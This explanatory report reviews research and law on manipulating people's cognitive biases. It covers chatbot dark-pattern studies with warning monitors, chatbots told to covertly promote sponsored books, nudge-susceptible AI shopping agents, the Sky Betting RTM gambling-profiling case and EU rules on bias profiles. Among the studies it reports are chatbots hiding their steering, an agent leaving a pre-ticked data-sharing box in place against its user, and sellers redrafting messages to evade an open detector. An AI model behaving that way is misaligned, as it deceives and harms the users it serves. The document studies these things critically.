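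To test it, the researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. At ten fixed points, the researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to use one of the five patterns, and the participant then made a choice. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

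One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, a form of inoculation, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups saw the dog's warnings during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| Group (30 people in each) | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
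|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with plain warnings differed reliably from the group without help (*p* = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a reply would work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some simpler tasks. The group required to reply did not differ reliably from either the group without help or the group with plain warnings.

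### Acting differently without noticing

Four in five participants flagged nothing at all. Flagging was the study's main outcome, and none of the four interventions reliably increased it.

One explanation is that people noticed more manipulation than they flagged, since someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it too. But people who saw plain warnings reported no more manipulation afterwards than people without help. They rated its presence at 3.1 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for people without help. Judging from the published figures, the warnings are unlikely to have raised ratings by more than about a third of a point.

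The warnings could also have worked without persuading anyone that the chatbot was manipulative. A bark may have made people pause and look at the hotels' ratings, or they may have taken it as a hint to choose the other option. The dog would then be a second adviser whose influence the user may not notice either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raise this concern and say that someone independent should audit both the monitor and the chatbot. They also suggest that a quick warning needs little attention, whereas writing a reply may distract people from the message they are supposed to examine. They did not measure attention, so this is a hypothesis.

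The warnings may also have made people more cautious in general, putting them off good suggestions too. In the group with plain warnings, the dog barked about 13 times per person over 28 messages, about four of them at messages the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. Participants also made choices after ordinary messages, which could show whether this happened, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report no results for these choices.

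Even some of the steered suggestions may have been worth taking. People followed 77% of those that came with flattery, but a suggestion can be good even if it comes with a compliment. The hotel choice is a better test because participants could check the facts. Of the 30 people without help, 15 (50%) chose the worse hotel, compared with four of the 30 who saw plain warnings (13%).

### What groups of 30 can show

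Plain warnings reduced following by 18 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 8 to 28 points calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The warnings probably had some effect in this experiment, but its size is very uncertain. With groups this small, an effect has to be about 14 points to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The 18-point reduction may therefore be an overestimate, as in small trials of nudges.

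The experiment provides even weaker evidence about which intervention is best. The required reply did 9 points worse than plain warnings, with an interval from about 20 points worse to 1 point better. The two briefings were within about 6 points of plain warnings, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A larger study might find that all four work about equally well.

Missing answers could also have affected the result. The final choice in each task came after harmful advice. Participants left 54 of these 300 choices blank, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted the blanks as refusals to follow the chatbot. If people who saw warnings left more blanks than people who didn't, the warnings would look more effective than they were. The choices were also imaginary, so participants didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay in it.

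### A "Sponsored" label on a sales pitch

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a much larger experiment in which a simpler kind of warning had little effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

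| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the average share of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

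The label and warning doubled the detection score but reduced choices of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. That reduction is about a sixth of the 34-point gap between the chatbot that promoted books and the one that merely listed them first. The 95% interval runs from a slight increase in steering to a cut of just over a third. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. They also tested the labels a few weeks after the unlabelled version, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Like the popups on political adverts, the labels seem to have had a weak effect at best.

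A label identifies the sponsored book but doesn't show how the chatbot is promoting it. The chatbots often steered people toward sponsored books by adding caveats to the others or describing them briefly and flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. AI Watchdog looks for this kind of imbalance when it checks for brand bias. A tool like Vigil, which marks phrases, would have trouble with it because there is no phrase to mark when the chatbot leaves out something good about a book.

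It isn't clear how much the steering harmed people. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book, those the chatbot had steered were no more likely than others to take the money. After learning the experiment's purpose, about 5% of the people in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot switched from the book to the dollar. The share was just as large among those who had seen the labels, so the labels evidently left out something they wanted to know.

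*AI Watchdog* mentions similar results from an earlier study of a GPT-4 shopping assistant, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024). People who realised that the assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

### When manipulators adapt

A seller whose messages set off warnings has a reason to change them, and might do so as the chatbots did in Salvi and colleagues' last group. When the researchers told these chatbots to hide their intentions, the chatbots made fewer personal appeals and described the other books more fully. People became worse at detecting the promotion, but they also chose sponsored books less often. Concealment removed about 60% of the extra steering, far more than the label did. A detector could therefore protect people by making sellers hold back, even if it seldom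 caught them.

However, those chatbots were hiding their manipulation from people, and were only instructed to be subtle. A seller trying to evade software might do much better. AI Watchdog's classifier is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so a seller could redraft each message until the classifier no longer flagged it. Li and Yin used a similar search to find misleading explanations that would work on a simulated person. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open model so that the monitor could eventually run on the user's own device, without sending private conversations to another company. Keeping the classifier secret would make it harder to evade, but also harder for outsiders to check.

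Detectors can also get worse without anyone trying to evade them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine models and chose Llama because it scored best, agreeing with the scripted labels 92% of the time, but agreement fell to about 80% in the experiment itself. The highest score in such a comparison is often partly luck.

Sellers could also manipulate people in ways the detector doesn't check. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study how an assistant could steer people by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a sponsored laptop is light but has a poor battery. An assistant could ask how much weight the customer wants to carry and never ask about battery life. Each question would be reasonable by itself, so a detector that judges one message at a time would probably find nothing wrong.

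### Letting an agent choose

Someone easily swayed could hand the decision to an AI agent, a program that visits websites and buys things for its user. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether agents would resist influence better. They ran 3,600 agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through an imaginary online grocery. Each agent made six choices between two products. In some versions of the shop, one product was already selected. In others, one product had a note saying it had the highest customer satisfaction.

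An agent that ignored these nudges would have chosen the nudged product about half the time. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, agents chose the preselected product 92% of the time and the one with the satisfaction note 96% of the time. Setting reasoning to high reduced the first figure to 86% but raised the second to 98%. The effect of reasoning varied by model. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's choice of preselected products from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had any visible effect on it.

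Halimeh and colleagues adapted their shop from *Who can be nudged?* (Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, 2021), which found in two experiments with 1,561 people that both kinds of nudge worked. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than those people had. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also found agents easier to sway than people. Nudges such as "This product is a best seller!" changed people's choices by about 10 percentage points, and often changed agents' choices several times as much.

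These results don't necessarily mean that the agents were biased. Halimeh and colleagues told them nothing about what the user liked, so relying on other customers' satisfaction was sensible. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran a cleaner test. They gave models two similar products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. Although these statements mean the same thing, GPT-4o still chose the product with the first description half the time when its price was about 22% higher. The wording didn't affect Llama 3.3 70B's choices.

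Weaknesses also differed between models in ways that human psychology wouldn't predict. A claim that only a few items were left swayed GPT-4o less than a 2% discount would, and it made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose the product. A seller would therefore have to test each model, but there are far fewer popular models than customers. Once a seller has found a phrase that works on one model, it could use that phrase on everyone whose agent relies on that model, so delegation can give many people the same weakness in place of their separate ones.

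An agent may be easier to correct than a person, though. According to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a "Sponsored" tag made an agent less likely to choose a product, whereas labels barely changed what Salvi's participants chose. An "Overall Pick" tag strongly attracted the agent, but the effect shrank to about an eighth of its original size when the researchers told the agent to ignore products' positions on the page and put price first. A user who cares mainly about price could give the same instruction.

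Users can also supervise their agents. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people complete some tasks themselves on websites that contained dark patterns, and watch recordings of an agent called Operator doing others. People could stop the agent if they disagreed with it. They avoided preselected harmful settings in 80% of cases when supervising and 33% when working alone, though these percentages are rough because each condition had about 11 people per task. They noticed slightly fewer dark patterns when supervising, because they looked mainly at what the agent was doing. They often stopped it for doing something unexpected, such as not reading the terms and conditions, so they avoided some manipulation without recognising it.

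Some agents noticed a problem and carried on anyway. Tang and colleagues describe one that saw that a consent box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, and concluded that it didn't need to do anything about it. It had the information it needed to protect its user, but treated finishing the task as the goal.

Whether delegation helps therefore depends on which weakness is being exploited. An agent with a calendar won't forget to cancel a newspaper trial, the step where the inert subscribers failed. But the same agent might accept a more expensive subscription at the start because the newspaper had preselected it.

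## Gambling operators that predict who is vulnerable

A betting company can use the same records to predict which customers will respond to an offer and which are being harmed by their gambling. Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online bookmaker, made both kinds of prediction. It rated one customer as valuable but never rated his risk of harm high enough to stop sending him offers. He sued the company and won in the High Court in January 2025, then lost in the Court of Appeal in April 2026. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear part of his appeal.

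### What a betting company knows

Betting sites record every deposit, bet and withdrawal, along with its time. A customer who deposits more money minutes after losing may be chasing the loss (gambling more to win the money back), and the company can see this pattern without asking the customer.

Evidence in the case showed that Sky Betting kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. It also received data from other firms, including 19,000 data points from Iovation. Sky Betting inferred some of its own data points, such as a customer's favourite time of day to gamble.

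The marketing team used this data in propensity models, which predict how likely someone is to do something. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, which relies heavily on the customer's lawyers, describes three of them. One predicted which people who bet outside matches would also bet during them, so the team could encourage them to. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. A third picked out "abnormally high activity customers" so the company could improve its offers to them, although heavy play can also be a sign of harm.

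A gambling company can improve its marketing models quickly because it soon learns whether a customer took up an offer. It rarely gets such quick or clear feedback on whether its models predicted harm correctly.

### A score for risk

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is Britain's data protection regulator. Its *Reprimand Bonne Terre Limited t/a Sky Betting and Gaming* (2024) describes CRISP, a risk model used by Bonne Terre, one of the companies behind Sky Betting. CRISP combines about 80 features of each customer with past records of self-exclusion, in which a customer formally agrees not to gamble. Some of these records come from GAMSTOP, a scheme that blocks people from all online gambling businesses licensed in Great Britain. CRISP outputs the probability that a customer will self-exclude.

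Self-exclusion is convenient to predict because the company has a record of it, but it isn't the same as harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers are gambling harmfully and 10 of them eventually exclude themselves. A model that predicted self-exclusion perfectly would find those 10 and miss the other 40, including people who don't think they have a problem and people who can't bring themselves to stop.

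A high CRISP score is one of more than 30 "suppression flags" that the company considers when deciding whom to leave out of its targeted marketing. Others include reaching a deposit limit, or being near a spending limit with nothing left in the account. Acting on some of these flags costs the company very little, since a customer who has reached a deposit limit can't deposit more money for the time being.

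The ICO gives no figure for CRISP's accuracy. But a model that only suppresses marketing can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong, because the people it flags by mistake only miss some offers. These mistakes mostly hurt the company, which loses sales, so it has a reason to set a high threshold for flagging someone.

### One customer, two scores

The courts call the customer RTM to protect his identity. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) notes that he describes himself as a "recovering online gambling addict". His claim covers roughly 2017 and 2018. By his own account, he had run out of money, was paying off loans, put any winnings straight back into gambling and had started to think about suicide.

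*Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler* (Bailiwick Express) reports that a gambling company selected a problem gambler for 114 email campaigns in August 2018 alone. Customers had to accept some of the offers quickly, and he responded to marketing even while he was playing. The Guardian reports that when he stopped using the site, the company was keen to "win back" his custom.

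The High Court judge, Rowena Collins Rice, found that the company's modelling had marked RTM as "high value" but never as risky enough for the company to hold back its marketing. The financial triggers were set higher than a man of his means could realistically reach, even when he was spending more than he had. The company's witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to the marketing team might also be the ones most at risk.

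RTM lost more than £45,000 over almost ten years, according to his lawyer in Insurance Journal (2025). That averages about £400 a month, though he may have lost far more in the worst months. A trigger set at losses of, say, £2,000 a month would flag a wealthy customer who could afford the loss and miss someone who gambled away a whole monthly wage of £1,500. A trigger based on the share of income lost would work better for poorer customers, but the company would need to know every customer's income.

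### What consent requires

Under data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a company has to prove that it was. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (Warby, 2026), RTM clicked "accept and close" in April 2017 on a banner about cookies, small files that let a website recognise a visitor's device. In July the company began sending him direct marketing, after recording a change in his preferences that he didn't remember making.

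In 2018, as stricter data protection rules approached, the company asked its customers to consent again. They had to scroll through new terms and tick two boxes, then do the same with a privacy notice. The company's records show that RTM ticked all four boxes and chose to keep his current marketing preferences. He said he hadn't read the notice, and that if he had ticked anything, it would have been to make the material go away.

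Collins Rice thought the 2018 process gave the company fairly good evidence that a typical customer had made a real choice. But she decided the court also had to look at RTM as an individual. She found that his consent was bound up with his craving to gamble and so was not given freely enough, though she said this might be "a fine balance". The company's direct marketing to him, and its use of cookies for that marketing, were therefore unlawful.

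She wrote that the company's profiling was "parasitic on the obtaining of the data" and the delivery of the marketing, meaning that it had no separate purpose that could make it lawful if those two steps were unlawful. Several news reports said that she had called the profiling "parasitic", as if she were condemning it.

### The appeal

The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned her decision. Warby held that consent depends on what a customer does and what the company has told and offered them. The customer's state of mind doesn't matter, so a court doesn't need to ask whether an addiction impaired the customer's decision.

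One of Warby's reasons was that the law defines consent as an "indication" of someone's wishes, which is something outward. Another was that no company could be sure of complying with Collins Rice's test, because it can't know what is going on in each customer's life, such as whether somebody is blackmailing them into clicking "accept". Warby also objected that her test seemed to measure consent on a scale without setting a threshold. And RTM had never argued that his addiction made his consent invalid, so the company had not had a fair chance to answer the point.

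Warby also rejected a compromise proposed by both the company and the ICO, under which consent could fail if the company knew, or ought to have known, that the customer was vulnerable. The compromise would have made a high risk score evidence against the company that calculated it. That could have discouraged companies from building risk models, although the words "ought to have known" would have made it harder for them to benefit from not checking whether customers were vulnerable.

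A company's knowledge may still matter in other ways. Sky Betting's lawyers accepted that a gambling company can't rely on its own "legitimate interests", another legal basis for using personal data, to market to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. Collins Rice had not found that Sky Betting had such grounds in RTM's case. Warby also suggested that using a customer's data might be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose, but RTM had not argued his case on that basis.

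The Court of Appeal also accepted the company's evidence that it did not use cookies to personalise its direct marketing to RTM. The company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Refusing cookies would therefore have done little to protect him from these emails, but opting out of marketing should have stopped them.

The UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026, according to its summary of *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). He has asked it to decide whether consent has a subjective element, among other questions, but the court has not specified in the summary which of them it will hear. His claim that the company used his data unfairly also remains undecided. The High Court postponed the question of compensation, so no court has yet worked out how much more, if at all, he gambled because of the marketing.

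### The regulators

The ICO's reprimand, announced in *Action taken against Sky Betting and Gaming for using cookies without consent* (2024), concerned a narrower problem. Between 10 January and 3 March 2023, the SkyBet website shared visitors' personal data with advertising technology companies before visitors could accept or reject advertising cookies. Code from one of these companies, MediaMath, helped place about 40 marketing cookies on people's devices. The ICO had begun investigating after the campaign group Clean Up Gambling published a report on the industry. It told the company about the cookies on 2 March, and the company fixed the problem the next day.

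Computer Weekly reports that the ICO found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. The ICO reprimanded the company but did not fine it. It accepted that the company's marketing suppression and other safeguards made the breach less serious, but noted that they protected only people with accounts. Visitors without accounts could still receive the cookies.

Gambling law deals with harm more directly. The Gambling Act 2005 created a licensing system under the Gambling Commission, which must issue codes of practice for operators, partly to protect "children and other vulnerable persons" from harm or exploitation. Under their licences, operators must look for signs of harm and act on what they find. They must also refuse to open accounts for people who have excluded themselves.

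Collins Rice had pointed out that neither regulation nor the company's own systems could protect every problem gambler. Warby replied that this may be true, but that filling the gap is Parliament's job, and courts should not do it by stretching the meaning of consent. He also said that a court deciding whether a company had used data fairly could consider whether the company had broken a gambling code.

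### Would seeing the profile have helped?

RTM recognised at the time that his gambling was harmful and out of control, but he didn't know how the company was using its records of it. He found out by requesting his data, and learned much more from what the lawsuit forced the company to disclose. The company argued that he must have noticed how closely its offers were tailored to him. Collins Rice believed him when he said he was astounded by the scale of the operation, and even by its existence.

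RTM would therefore have learned little from a message saying that he gambled too much. An explanation that the company had chosen an offer because of his heavy play would at least have been new to him. It might have made him angry enough to opt out, or it might have made no difference.

To find out whether such feedback works, an operator could show a randomly chosen half of its heaviest gamblers their own losses or risk score, then compare both groups' deposits and playing time over the following year. Without a control group, the feedback would probably seem more effective than it was. Suppose a customer who usually loses £300 a month loses £1,000, and the operator then contacts them. Their losses will probably fall the next month even if the message has no effect. Comparing people who choose to look at their feedback with people who don't is also misleading, because those who look may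 already have decided to cut down.

Even a randomised trial could exaggerate the benefit if it counted only money spent with one company, since customers might move their gambling to another site. Bank records would show whether they had.

### Who pays for a warning

A gambling company can often see that someone is in trouble before their family can, but it also profits from their losses. Suppose that leaving a customer out of its marketing costs the company *V* in lost profit, and that marketing to someone who is gambling harmfully costs it an average of *F* in fines and compensation. If *p* is the probability that this customer is gambling harmfully, a company that cared only about profit would stop its marketing when

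*p* > *V* / *F*

If *F* is £1,000, the company would stop at a 10% risk for a customer worth £100, but only at a 50% risk for a customer worth £500. It would never stop for one worth more than £1,000. The most profitable customers would get the least protection. If the penalty were instead five times each customer's value, the threshold would be 20% for everyone.

Neither judgment shows that Sky Betting set its triggers by this kind of reasoning. The company says it has made significant changes to its controls over the past six years, and Collins Rice acknowledged that the industry's practices had developed since RTM was a customer.

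An outside auditor could check whether a company's marketing and risk models conflict. The auditor would randomly sample the customers with the highest marketing scores, interview them about harm from gambling, and count how many of the harmed customers the risk model had flagged. RTM would have been one of the customers the risk model missed in 2018.

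## Who may hold a profile of a person's weaknesses

A tool that predicts someone's biases to protect them has to keep a record of those biases, at least briefly, and a manipulator would want the same record. The European Union's bans on manipulation limit what companies can do with such records, but the strictest bans apply only when serious harm is likely. Giving users control over their profiles reduces some of the risks, but it can't stop an outsider from building a profile without their involvement.

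### How a protective record could be turned against someone

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) discusses models that represent how a particular person thinks, change as new data arrive, and guide how others treat that person. One example is Diego, an invented patient with depression. Before changing his treatment, his clinic uses a model of him to simulate how he might react, for instance whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or make him ashamed. An insurer could later use the same model to predict whether he will keep up his treatment, and a platform could use it to choose the message he would find hardest to resist.

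There is evidence that companies reuse personal data for different purposes. Sky Betting used its customer records both to market to customers and to predict which of them were at risk. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online therapy service, of giving Facebook and other companies information about its clients for advertising, after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle the case and admitted no wrongdoing.

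Criminals have also used stolen records of this kind. In 2020 a hacker who had taken patients' notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, threatened to publish them unless the patients paid. This was blackmail rather than the subtler manipulation that a bias profile might allow.

An outsider may be able to build a profile instead of stealing or buying one. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of someone's thinking that others build without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The builder could use browsing records, purchased data, workplace monitoring or information that other people supply. Simple versions already exist, such as British insurers' predictions of which customers would renew. Bonagiri and colleagues also imagine a model that shows which arguments a person accepts when tired and which relatives influence them. That model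 is still hypothetical, and it would probably be hard to build, because the evidence that models can predict an individual's biases is weak.

Someone might also put pressure on users to share their profiles. Bonagiri and colleagues offer only arguments for this risk, but an insurance example shows how it could arise. Suppose an insurer expects four customers to cost it £300, £400, £500 and £600 a year. If it can't tell them apart, it charges each of them the average, £450. The two cheapest customers can save money by sharing profiles that show they are careful. Once they do, the average for the other two rises to £550, so the third customer shares as well and the fourth pays £600. The insurer hasn't forced anyone to share, but it can now infer that a customer who keeps a profile private is expensive to insure.

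### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two bans on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

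Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". A regulator must also show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

Neither ban mentions cognitive biases. The 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* bring them under Article 5(1)(a) by explaining that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. The guidelines interpret Article 5(1)(b) more narrowly. It can protect people in extreme poverty or heavy debt, but not people who are merely lonely, since anyone can be lonely. For the same reason, it presumably would not protect people just because they tend to forget renewals or accept defaults.

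According to the Commission, Article 5(1)(a) can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, which Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't. A company therefore couldn't always escape the ban by telling customers which weakness it was using. But under Recital 29 of the Act, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

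Article 5 gained further bans on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### An assistant that waits for impatience

Suppose a shopping assistant learns that a user gets impatient late in the evening, and saves its most expensive offers for that time. This technique probably counts as manipulative. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a company secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A regulator could test whether the timing distorts behaviour by having the assistant make the same offers at random times and comparing what people buy.

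Significant harm would be harder to show. A user who pays €4 too much for headphones loses very little. If 5 million users do the same, the company gains €20 million, but the Commission says that the effect on each individual must be significant too. An assistant that used the same timing to sell expensive loans to people who couldn't repay them would be much more likely to break the ban.

Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't normally apply, because impatience is not on its list. It might apply if the assistant targeted children, people in debt, or people whose impatience came from a disability such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It might apply even if the assistant didn't know about the disability. The Commission suggests, in discussing poverty, that a company can target a group through a closely related characteristic, such as a postcode. A regulator could reason the same way about a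 pattern of impatient behaviour that closely tracks a disability.

Hidden steering that helps people can also fall outside these bans. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which the bans don't cover because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

The bans also don't stop a company from predicting that someone is impatient and keeping a record of it. That falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights to see, correct and delete data about them, and limits the use of data for new purposes. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that these rights don't go far enough. Someone who lets a clinic use their data may not realise that the clinic will run simulations of them. A prediction may also exist only as numbers inside a model, where it is hard to inspect or correct.

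### Consumer law, platforms and political adverts

Several other EU rules could apply to someone who uses a bias profile.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practices likely to change a consumer's decision | Influence outside commerce |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Dark patterns on online platforms | Other websites, and practices already covered by the directive above or the GDPR |
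| Digital Services Act, Articles 26(3) and 28(2) | Platform adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, or that targets children | Adults' bias profiles that contain no sensitive data |
| Political advertising regulation | Targeting online political adverts without explicit consent, or with data that didn't come from the person | Commercial adverts |

The shopping assistant is more likely to break the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive than the AI Act, because the directive doesn't require significant harm. A regulator usually asks how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. That test is poorly suited to judging an offer timed for one person's weak moment. However, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

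The political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, deals more directly with the trade in profiles. A campaign couldn't lawfully target online adverts at a voter using a profile bought from a protective app, because the data must come from the voter, with explicit consent. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data and targeting people who are at least a year below voting age. Campaigns must disclose how they target adverts, including any use of AI, but the popup experiments suggest that disclosure alone may not make the adverts much less persuasive.

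### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader with an online interface, not just platforms. The Act would also let the Commission add to a blacklist of banned designs without a new law.

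The proposal also recognises that people can become vulnerable through their circumstances as well as their age or disability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this broader view in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair someone's judgement, and ordinary impatience at the end of the day probably isn't.

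Article 12 would extend the platform rules on profiling with sensitive data, and on profiling children, to other traders' adverts. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 doesn't include it. If a trader knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a child or vulnerable, Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to cause harm.

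Traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This avoids making every trader profile its customers' weaknesses, but it also rewards traders for not checking whether customers are vulnerable, much as the compromise proposed in the Sky Betting appeal might have done.

The consumer group BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, credits the proposal with useful new bans but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), objects that it leaves people unprotected against online tracking and the trade in data. This is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent shadow twins, because outsiders would build them from tracking and purchased data.

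### Letting users see and edit the profile

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues describe TalkTuner, which they built to show people what a chatbot infers about them. They trained simple classifiers to read the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the language model's internal activity as it processes a conversation.

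TalkTuner's dashboard, beside the chat, shows the model's top guess for each of the user's attributes, with a confidence from 0 to 100%, and updates it during the conversation. Users can change a guess. If someone pins "male", TalkTuner sets the model's confidence that the user is a man to 100%, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

In a study with 19 people, participants appreciated a dashboard that showed what the chatbot inferred. It helped them spot biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. But the study didn't test whether they became harder to manipulate.

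The dashboard shows only what its classifiers are built to detect, so a chatbot could respond to a user's impatience without anything appearing on the screen. The dashboard also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that run closed chatbots don't give to outsiders. Correcting a wrong guess may leave the company with a more accurate profile, as with the interests people delete from Facebook. Pinning a value doesn't change the conversation, so another program could still make the original inference from it.

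### Keeping the profile on the user's device

A company can't lose or sell a profile that never leaves the user's phone. Vigil can already analyse web pages without sending any text elsewhere, and a tool that kept a bias profile could work the same way.

The profile would still be exposed to malware and to anyone who can unlock the phone, such as a controlling partner. An employer or insurer could ask to see it. The company that makes the tool could also release an update that starts uploading profiles, and few users would notice.

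The tool's behaviour could also reveal what the profile contains. If it hides offers with countdown timers from one user but not from others, a seller who detects this may guess that countdowns work on that user. Hiding these offers from everyone would reveal less, but it would also block some that people wanted to see.

### Deleting it

A tool could limit how much a thief or a new owner can get by deleting each prediction as soon as the user has dealt with the offer it was about. But this would also delete the history that some useful warnings depend on, such as "you have forgotten to cancel your last three trials".

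Deleting a profile doesn't remove copies that other companies hold, and it may not undo what a model learned from it. A seller can also rebuild the profile from new behaviour. A newspaper reader who deleted their profile, for instance, would start to create another by clicking on articles.

Bonagiri and colleagues want people to be able to pause, restrict, export or retire models of themselves. They also propose separate permissions for collecting data, modelling someone's thinking, running simulations and sharing the results, so a company can't treat one click as agreement to everything. This would make reuse harder to hide, but many people would probably click through the extra requests, as RTM said he would have done with Sky Betting's new terms.

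### A duty of loyalty

A company that holds a profile with the user's permission could still use it against them. A duty of loyalty would forbid this. Lawyers and trustees owe such duties to the people they act for, and the American legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed one for companies that people trust with their data. Under such a duty, the shopping assistant could use its knowledge of someone's impatience to hold back an expensive offer until the morning, but not to time the offer for when they were most likely to accept it.

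Courts would have to decide what counts as acting in the user's interests, which is difficult when nobody can be sure whether a choice was a mistake. Users would also struggle to tell when a company had been disloyal, as RTM's case shows, so regulators would probably need the power to inspect companies' models and what they optimise for.

A duty of loyalty also depends on a relationship of trust. It could bind an assistant that someone has chosen to use, but a data broker may build a shadow twin of someone it has never dealt with.
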